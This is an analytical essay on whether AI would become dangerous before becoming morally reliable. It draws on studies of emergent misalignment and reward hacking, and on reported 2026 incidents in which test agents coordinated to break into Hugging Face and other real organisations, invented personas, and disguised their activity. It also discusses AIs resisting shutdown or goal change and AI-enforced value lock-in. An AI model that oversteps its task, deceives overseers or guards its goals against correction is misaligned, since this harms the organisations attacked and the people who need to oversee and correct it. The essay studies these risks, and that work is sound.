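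Müller and Cannon illustrate the distinction with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They argue that an AI must think like the general to be an existential risk. An ordinary chess program considers only the board. A program that decided to take over the electricity supply to improve its chess would have considered the wider situation, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should not also ask whether chess was worth it.

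If this is right, an AI would gain the ability to threaten humanity and the ability to question its goals at the same time. Omnizoid relies on a similar idea in claiming that an AI able to escape human control would be intelligent enough to discover moral truths.

Häggström answers that all the reasoning in these examples is instrumental, and that he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. The general gives up the battle to win the war, without asking whether her side ought to win it. The chess program looks beyond the board only for ways to win at chess. Humans who are good at finding unexpected means can often also question their ends, but the general's example does not show that the two abilities must go together.

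Häggström thinks a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but he is unsure how often it would. People seem to do this more than other animals, and he says that "extrapolating wildly" might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. However, he thinks how often it reflects may depend on how people design it. He still expects the AI to keep its goal in most cases.

The timing objection doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Müller and Cannon conclude that the main issue we face is "highly capable instrumental AI", which could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. They don't count this as a risk from superintelligence, but it is the kind of danger the timing objection concerns, because on their account such an AI need not be able to question its goals. Dung similarly notes that an AI might overpower humanity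 by being superior in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. So even if a more capable AI would eventually see that its goals were wrong, a less capable one might already have done the damage.

### Knowing without caring

An AI that questioned its goals and found the right moral answers would still have to act on them. The philosopher Peter Railton gives one reason to hope that it would. According to Dung, Railton draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, an AI might not be able to become highly intelligent without also becoming responsive to morality.

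Dung replies that skill at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. A superintelligence could give the best answer to every question about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, even if its only goal was to make paperclips. Similarly, a student can get full marks in an exam on what an oath requires while thinking the oath is nonsense.

People sometimes change their final goals after reflection, so Dung has to explain why an AI might not. He suggests comparing an AI's final goals to basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better explanation is that reasoning may shape human goals, while training may fix an AI's goals by a separate process.

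In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to score highly. Developers can make a system skilful at pursuing almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a system able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks could also be trained to pursue almost any reward. Such broad ability might be compatible with only a narrower range of rewards.

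Omnizoid draws the opposite lesson from the same training methods. Because developers can't write values directly into an AI, he doubts that it would have built-in desires strong enough to resist reflection. He thinks that someone who cared only about paperclips would realise, on first experiencing pleasure, that it was more worth producing than paperclips. But a desire may be powerful even if nobody deliberately put it there. Many addicts, for example, continue despite knowing that they should stop.

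Dung argues that moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, would not protect anyone, even though it seems to rule out an AI that knows what is right and doesn't care. In the 2020 PhilPapers figures he cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics favoured internalism and 45% externalism. Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Even those who hold the strong version accept that people can discuss morality expertly and feel no inclination to be moral. They just deny that these people are making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that its statement was insincere.

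The formula for the moral threshold gives the same result. If externalism is true, the AI has moral knowledge but not the motivation to act on it, so *R* is high. If internalism is true, the AI never had genuine moral knowledge, so *K* is high. *M* is high in both cases, so settling the dispute would not make the AI any safer.

### The argument from human conduct

Humans are the only minds of human-level intelligence that anyone has been able to observe for long. Their behaviour suggests a simple argument:

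1. People of ordinary and high intelligence do grave wrongs, sometimes knowing that what they do is wrong.
2. So human-level intelligence is not enough to ensure moral conduct.
3. AI near the human level could be dangerous.
4. So AI could be dangerous before its intelligence ensured moral conduct.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, lists scientists and mathematicians whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to appalling. The list runs from Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs, and Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological weapons programme and its experiments on prisoners. Armstrong takes such examples as a hint that intelligence does not affect ethics much.

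Aaronson has a different impression. He grants that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious professorships, but thinks that they were mostly mediocrities who resented better colleagues, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. Neither man's list is a proper sample, so neither is strong evidence of how closely intelligence and morality are correlated. But the argument requires only some clear cases of highly intelligent people doing terrible things, and Armstrong's list includes such cases. One is Philipp Lenard, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and became a committed Nazi.

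Premise 3 is plausible because an AI differs from a single person in ways that have little to do with intelligence. One dishonest accountant can ruin a company. Developers can run many thousands of copies of an AI at once, and every copy may have the same faults.

Omnizoid considers the objection that intelligent psychopaths show that being clever doesn't make people care about others. He replies that even clever psychopaths care about their own suffering. He thinks that to see why they must also care about other people's, they would have to follow a complex argument of Parfit's and then act on it. He adds that most people suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will, but a fully rational AI would not.

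This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a perfectly rational mind would be moral, but it also supports a premise of the argument from human conduct. If people must follow a difficult argument and then overcome a weakness that nearly everyone has, reliable moral conduct probably requires more than human-level intelligence or rationality. An AI could become dangerous well before it was fully rational.

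A better reply is that human behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI would behave. Natural selection made people favour themselves and their relatives, so they often do wrong even when they are intelligent enough to know better. An AI has no such evolutionary history. Bostrom remarks that even an alien would probably have some of the motives typical of evolved creatures, perhaps concerning food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not have any of them. Selfishness also distorts moral beliefs. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) cites an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that the evolutionary origins of our values undermine egoism but not universal benevolence. An AI without our evolved bias might therefore find it easier than we do to see what is right and to do it.

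The reply does weaken the argument. If every human wrong came from evolved selfishness, we could infer almost nothing from human conduct about an AI that lacked it. But many wrongs have other sources. Officials have helped organise massacres out of obedience, and zealots have killed for causes that brought them no personal gain.

An AI could also behave selfishly without having evolved to be selfish. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any lasting goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for the goal if it continues to exist. An AI that wanted only to cure a disease might therefore resist being switched off, even though it did not value survival for its own sake.

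Evolution gave us kindness as well as selfishness. One theory that Dale and Saad describe traces human moral values to an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people to cooperate. An AI inherits neither trait from evolution, and a lack of selfishness would not by itself make it considerate. Any concern it has for people must come from its training or its own reasoning, and if it is trained on human writing, it may pick up human vices along with human virtues.

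The argument still supports the conclusion that human-level intelligence does not by itself guarantee moral conduct. Anyone who expects AI to be morally reliable at about that level therefore needs a further reason, and a lack of evolved selfishness provides part of one.

### Evidence from language models

Language models now provide some evidence that doesn't depend on analogies with humans. They are already good at giving moral advice that people approve of. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

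Readers may prefer an answer because it is well written, so *MoReBench* (Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tests the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and over 23,000 criteria, written by experts, for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. A criterion might require the model to notice that a proposed solution would break a promise. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. This is evidence against the idea that moral reasoning automatically improves along with the abilities that could make AI dangerous. It also shows that a single scale is a crude measure of a model's capabilities.

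In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that would account for the choices. Larger models were more consistent; for example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The preferences of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable.

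The models were becoming more coherent and more similar, but this is not the same as becoming more moral. A committed racist, for example, can have perfectly consistent preferences. Some of the models' preferences were ugly. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and some models valued themselves above some humans. It is also unclear how far answers to such artificial questions reveal anything that would guide a model's behaviour.

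Experiments on conduct are more worrying. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. When the researchers then asked the model a set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The problem also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something from the deception in the original examples, beyond how to write bad code.

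The extra training is very unlikely to have erased GPT-4o's knowledge that slavery is wrong. A small amount of training on a narrow task made two versions of the model behave very differently, though their knowledge and general ability were much the same. At this level of capability, then, good conduct depended on training, and intelligence did little to preserve it. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, the newer and more capable GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers, up to about half the time.

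Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that such problems could also arise from realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when carrying out tasks, so an examiner who only talked to it would have overestimated its moral reliability.

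All these experiments used models that developers have since surpassed, and the last two deliberately set up conditions that might produce bad behaviour. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often current systems misbehave. The experiments do show that a model can give good moral answers and still act badly.

We can learn much less from the studies about whether moral truths exist. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to give answers that people like. If the models condemn torture, that may be because torture is objectively wrong or just because most people who write about it condemn it. Agreement between models adds little evidence, since they learn from much the same text and can pick up the same mistakes. If evolution has distorted human moral beliefs, the models may have learned those distortions too.

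A more informative experiment would be to train a model on text with every criticism of slavery removed. If the model came to condemn slavery as its abilities grew, and models trained on the writings of very different cultures did the same, that would be some evidence for moral convergence. An anti-realist could still say that the models had worked out the implications of values already present in the text, such as sympathy for people in pain.

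Premise 1 doesn't depend on the outcome of such an experiment. A realist who is certain that sabotage and deception are wrong can check whether models reliably avoid them. So far models don't, and greater capability alone has not fixed the problem.

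## Harm from AI systems that are capable but not morally reliable

The timing objection's first premise also depends on how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe. If only a superintelligence could cause one, AI might well become morally reliable first. But less capable AI can also be dangerous, though people who trust in moral convergence often picture a dangerous AI as one that outthinks everybody. In 2026, several systems well short of superintelligence attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

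### Danger without superintelligence

A program can do a lot of damage without any intelligence. In 1988 a graduate student released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time. The damage came from its speed and the number of copies.

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer. They can have the same advantages and also considerable skill. If copies of an agent can communicate, each can use what the others discover, so a group may be able to do things that no single copy could. Let *D*(*n*) be the lowest capability at which *n* cooperating copies could cause a catastrophe. *D*(*n*) presumably falls as *n* grows.

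AI also has to be more reliable the more often it runs. Suppose an agent has an independent chance *q* of doing something terrible on each run. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in 20,000, this is about 5% over a thousand runs and over 99% over a hundred thousand. A person with the same chance of doing something terrible each working day would probably retire without ever having done so. So a level of moral reliability that would be excellent in one person could be far too low in an AI that runs in many copies.

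An agent skilled at finding flaws in software, but with poor judgement about whether to use them, could do little on an isolated computer, but hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on networks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the events of 2026. He said the losses of control so far had happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets".

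### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. To complete an exercise, an agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to have no access to the internet or to each other.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. An agent stuck on one of these discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff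 and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' records.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, gave each other orders, and passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. METR found that together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the test would be scored. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

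The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The company reported no effect on customer data or its products. It also admitted that an internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

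The attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag by a shortcut. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, because the published description of ExploitGym mentions such a check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag for full marks. The agents were skilled enough to break into a technology company, but they showed very poor judgement in doing so.

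### Other incidents in 2026

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to attack a fictional target. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact before publication hadn't noticed anything.

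Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is close to the value of *q* in the calculation above. However, a rate from faulty tests is a poor guide to what agents do elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate in a single evaluation. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

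In another case, on 20 October, about 40 AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics benchmark. The company Trajectory Labs had told them to obtain the official answers to problems that don't exist and never to give up, but nobody had told them to hack anything. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, some agents found their way back to the real site after the researchers moved them to a copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

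On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a milder case, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

People sometimes suspect AI of causing computer failures that probably have other causes. When outages hit Microsoft, an American airline and a large bank in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, such as a software bug and a problem with network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

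### How close these systems are to causing a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to being a catastrophe. The victims could change their passwords and rebuild their servers. An agent that can break into a company's computers is still far from being able to kill large numbers of people or permanently disable a country's infrastructure, and people would fight back much harder against those attacks.

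The test conditions also explain part of what happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards the models normally have, in order to measure their full abilities. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible. Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

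But a faulty set-up better explains how an agent could do harm than why it chose to. Most employees don't steal from a safe just because their manager forgot to lock it. AISI also found that impossible tasks were only part of the cause. In some runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Outside the laboratory, people will sometimes give agents impossible tasks, wrong information and too much access, and no one will have made sure that these mistakes are harmless.

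The incidents are mainly evidence about conduct. The best evidence about capability comes from OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra. In August the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. By September it had concluded that Astra did, which made it the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

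- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model that meets either condition could plausibly do severe harm, but "Critical" is a category of skill and doesn't imply that the model could bring down a society. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI was testing its own product for a kind of failure it already knew about.

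The published evidence from 2026 shows one model with exceptional offensive skill and other, less skilled models with bad conduct. A catastrophe would require both in the same system, along with access and a failure of the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, in an essay calling for slower development. Still, the swarm he describes is not a superintelligence. If such a swarm could appear before AI became morally reliable, the danger threshold would lie below the moral threshold.

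### Missing insight or missing motivation

The incidents give some evidence about whether these systems fell short of the moral threshold in moral knowledge (*K*) or in reliably acting on their moral beliefs (*R*).

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that the attack was outside their task, according to METR's analysis of their written reasoning (the notes a model produces as it works). METR saw none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. Some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's findings came a month after Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not even have considered the attack cheating.

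A few agents did stop. One described the break-in as "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. When another proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to private data, a third vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate someone, although the group was hacking at the time. But METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so.

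This looks like moral knowledge without sufficient motivation, but knowing that an act is outside one's task is only knowing something about one's instructions. A cleaner may know that she isn't supposed to enter a certain office and see nothing immoral in entering it. The agents that spoke of ethics are better evidence of moral knowledge, but they were a minority.

Some agents may also have had false moral beliefs about who was entitled to give permission. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Many agents were also generous to each other, and ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test because the results would help the others. One called this "altruistic". The agents seem to have had something like moral motivation,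 but, as human gangs and armies often have, they directed nearly all of it towards each other and hardly any towards Hugging Face.

Anthropic's three incidents are easier to interpret, because each involved a different model:

| Model | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real | Carried on each time |
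| Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Published the malicious package |
| A newer research model | Eventually concluded that the company it had broken into was real | Stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. This false belief conveniently removed the objection to publishing. People who want to do something they think is wrong often find a reason to believe that this case is different. More moral knowledge would not have helped Mythos 5, because its moral judgement was already correct.

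On balance, a lack of motivation explains more of these cases than a lack of insight, which suggests that *R* was above the level of these models. The evidence has weaknesses, though, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour, and AISI has not established when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. METR had far too much material for three people to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made many mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that its reviewing agents had lied.

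A defender of convergence could reply that the newest models behaved best. Anthropic noticed this pattern in its own three cases but warned that they were too few for a firm conclusion. Astra's results also fit the pattern. If it continues, *R* may be only a little above the present level, and the interval could be short. But OpenAI attributes Astra's good conduct to years of work on alignment, including more careful grading during training. If that is right, the improvement came from safety work and gives little support to the idea that more intelligent systems become good by default.

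### After one AI becomes morally reliable

Even if a superintelligent AI eventually reached the moral threshold, the other systems in use at the time would be no better than before. Companies would keep using older models because they were cheaper or because replacing them was inconvenient.

Open-weight models would be even harder to get rid of. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. A developer can't recall those copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July.

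With a gap of four months, the best open-weight models would probably be only just below the moral threshold when the leading AI crossed it, so they would be about as capable as an AI can be without being morally reliable. Open-weight models released a few months later might be good, but the earlier ones would still exist, and anyone could run as many copies as they could afford. The danger would therefore outlast the interval, which ends when the first AI becomes morally reliable. Some safety work that takes effect only after that point, such as better protection for power grids, would still be useful.

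A good superintelligence might be able to restrain other AI systems, but it would need authority, access and time to do so. It would be better at repairing software flaws than weaker systems were at finding them, and it could watch for attacks faster than any human team could. If it had enough of a lead and used it well, the remaining systems might be no more than a nuisance.

Authority could be the hardest of these to obtain. To shut down a dangerous model on somebody else's computer, the superintelligence would have to break in or get permission. The agents in July broke into other people's systems for what seemed a good reason, and a morally reliable AI might well think it had no right to do the same. Or it might conclude that preventing a catastrophe justified the intrusion, as most people would accept breaking a window to put out a fire. If it asked for permission, governments would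 have to decide whether to believe that it was good. An AI that wanted power for bad reasons would make the same request and probably offer the same arguments, so people would be right to hesitate unless they could reliably tell the two apart.

Even with permission, the superintelligence could not restrain a system it could not find or reach. A group could run an open-weight model on private, offline machines until it was ready to act. The superintelligence could protect likely targets instead, but it would need access to them, and many hospitals and water companies use old equipment that nobody can repair remotely.

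A superintelligence would need time for all of this, and attacks can be quick. The agents in July took less than three days to go from their first request for help to running code on Hugging Face's servers. In Anthropic's case, the public site's automatic defences removed the malicious package within about an hour, but 15 systems had run it by then. A superintelligence would respond faster, but if weaker systems had already passed the danger threshold, it would have to find and repair the worst weaknesses before one of those systems caused a catastrophe.

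## Irreversible steps during a rapid rise in capability

The second premise of the timing objection is that some of the harm AI could do in the interval is irreversible. Here, a harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if somebody could but almost certainly won't. The definition includes the second case because a morally wise superintelligence can repair harm only if it comes to exist and has the power to act.

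### What a morally wise AI could repair

Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm, since not even a superintelligence could bring back the dead, but its effect on the distant future is less clear. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, argues that other civilisations might take humanity's place. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that no civilisation replaced ours. Assuming the replacements would be as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would then do perhaps 75% less for the long-term future than it first seems to.

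MacAskill thinks an AI that killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so anyone who calls the killing bad for the long term must judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. That judgement is harder to defend if moral realism is true, since the AI might become morally wise a few years after the killing and then govern better than people ever did. Someone who cares only about the total value of the future might be content with that. Most people would still call it a catastrophe, because the later civilisation would do nothing for the people the AI had killed.

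If an AI seized power without killing everyone, it could still free the survivors once it converged. The seizure would be permanent only if something prevented the AI from converging or from acting on what it had learned.

Lock-in of values could do this. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global lock-in of values, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. Values can be locked in even if change is still possible. For example, a dynasty has locked in serfdom if it could free its serfs at any time but never will.

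Lock-in would do no harm if the surviving values were the right ones. But locking in the wrong values would be worse for the long-term future than human extinction followed by moral convergence, because no powerful, morally wise AI would ever exist to repair the damage.

### How values could last indefinitely

A natural objection is that nothing in politics has ever lasted. Empires fall, and children reject their parents' beliefs. MacAskill answers that people have lost control of the future for reasons that advanced AI could remove: they die, they can't choose the values of the next generation, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. By his account, *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

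1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AI the power to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. Store copies of the AI's parameters in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs now in charge still have the same goal after years of learning.

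MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US constitution. This step could also block moral convergence. If one of the enforcing AIs came to see, after long reflection, that the constitution was unjust, the check would show that its goal had changed, and the other AIs would correct or delete it as if it had malfunctioned.

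A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and halves that chance in each later one. Its chance of lasting forever is then about 81%. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, the government would eventually lose power. An AI in the interval might therefore take an irreversible step long before it could control the world permanently, if it could keep power while its methods of control improved.

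Space settlement could cause harm that even a morally wise superintelligence could not undo. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. If an AI with bad values sent such spacecraft first, an AI on Earth with better values might be unable to take those systems back.

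This is all speculative, and MacAskill is not confident that any of it will happen. He estimates that events this century will settle a good deal of how the future goes, reducing the expected variance in its value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That estimate is a personal judgement about unprecedented events. But the timing objection requires only that some irreversible harm be reasonably likely, and extinction alone would meet that requirement for anyone who cares about the people now alive.

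### Whether an AI would prevent its own convergence

An AI that judges every change by its present goal has a reason to prevent that goal from changing. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". For example, an AI that wanted only to maximise a mine's output might refuse an upgrade if it predicted that its more capable self would think it wrong to poison the river and would close the mine.

The AI might try to make its goal resistant to change. MacAskill gives the example of a person who alters his own mind so that he wants to obey his religious teacher and wants to keep that preference. Or the AI might avoid moral knowledge. Internalism is supposed to make convergence more likely, but it also gives an agent a motive to do so. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their essay on convergence, also from Forethought, that if internalism is true, people may prefer not to learn moral facts that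 would move them to act against their own interests. They suggest that this may be why people dislike being lectured about giving to charity.

A defender of convergence can reply that real moral understanding would override any such protection. If the mining AI truly understood that poisoning the river was wrong, it would also see that protecting its willingness to do so was wrong, and it would remove the protection. Similarly, a man who has lost his faith does not usually feel bound by his old vow never to doubt it.

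This reply must be correct for any AI above the moral threshold, by the definition of moral convergence. But an AI below the threshold could choose to stay there by refusing upgrades, and could stop anyone from building a more capable system. Similarly, the elders of a sect who notice that members lose their faith at university can forbid members to go, without having to win arguments with graduates. Moral convergence would still be true, since any sufficiently capable mind would converge, but no such mind would ever exist.

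This would be difficult. The AI would have to foresee its own conversion and hold enough power to stop its rivals from overtaking it. It would also have to keep that power without becoming more capable, although permanent control might eventually require abilities that it had decided never to acquire. If the moral threshold were only slightly above the danger threshold, an AI between the two could perhaps kill many people but could hardly rule the world forever. Prevention is therefore a serious possibility mainly if the moral threshold is high.

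Defenders of convergence can also reply that an AI that expects better reasoning to change its goal already has evidence that something is wrong with the goal, just as an accountant who expects a careful audit to find a mistake in her figures should already doubt them. A Kantian would find this persuasive, but a Humean would say that the AI is more like someone who learns that a drug would make him love gambling, which gives him no reason to gamble now and a good reason to avoid the drug.

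Even if the Kantian is right, an AI below the moral threshold might not respond to the evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would accept every argument that would persuade them after millions of years of reflection. They compare presenting such arguments to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Some AIs below the threshold might be more open-minded than the priest, but a single powerful AI that wasn't could be enough to cause irreversible harm.

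### A simple model of the risk

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. Let *h* again be a constant yearly risk of irreversible catastrophe and *T* the length of the interval in years. The chance of catastrophe during the interval is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

| Yearly risk *h* | Length *T* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 years | 18% |
| 0.05 | 1 year | 5% |
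| 0.2 | 1 year | 18% |
| 0.4 | 1 year | 33% |

The chance of catastrophe depends only on the product of the yearly risk, *h*, and the length of the interval, *T*. If AI developed four times as fast, the interval would shrink from four years to one, and the chance would fall from 18% to 5% if the yearly risk stayed the same. If the yearly risk rose fourfold, to 0.2, the chance would stay at 18%. If it rose eightfold, to 0.4, the chance would be 33%.

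### The argument for racing

Some believers in convergence could accept the timing objection and conclude that we should build superintelligence as fast as possible, to shorten the dangerous interval before a morally reliable AI could protect us. A younger Yudkowsky similarly wanted to hurry because he feared that nanoweapons would come first.

The argument has some force because some risks accumulate with time. Each year that dangerous AI is widely available, a user might start a pandemic with it, and a nuclear war could happen in any year, with or without AI. Stopping partway could therefore be worse than continuing. At a constant yearly risk of 5%, a thirty-year interval would bring a 78% chance of catastrophe.

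Other risks come with each step in capability, however long the step takes. Whenever developers train a more capable system, they may give it bad goals without noticing, and it may be the first able to seize power or stop people from changing its goals. Suppose AI must pass through ten generations between the danger threshold and the moral threshold, and each brings a 2% risk of irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is about 18% whether the generations take four years or one.

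The same result follows from the formula for the length of the interval, *T* = (*M* − *D*) / *g*, where *g* is the rate at which capability grows. If each unit of capability brings a risk *c*, then the yearly risk is *h* = *cg*, and

*hT* = *cg* × (*M* − *D*) / *g* = *c*(*M* − *D*).

The rate *g* cancels out, so a faster rise in capability does not reduce the risk. We could reduce the risk only by making each step safer or by bringing the two thresholds closer together.

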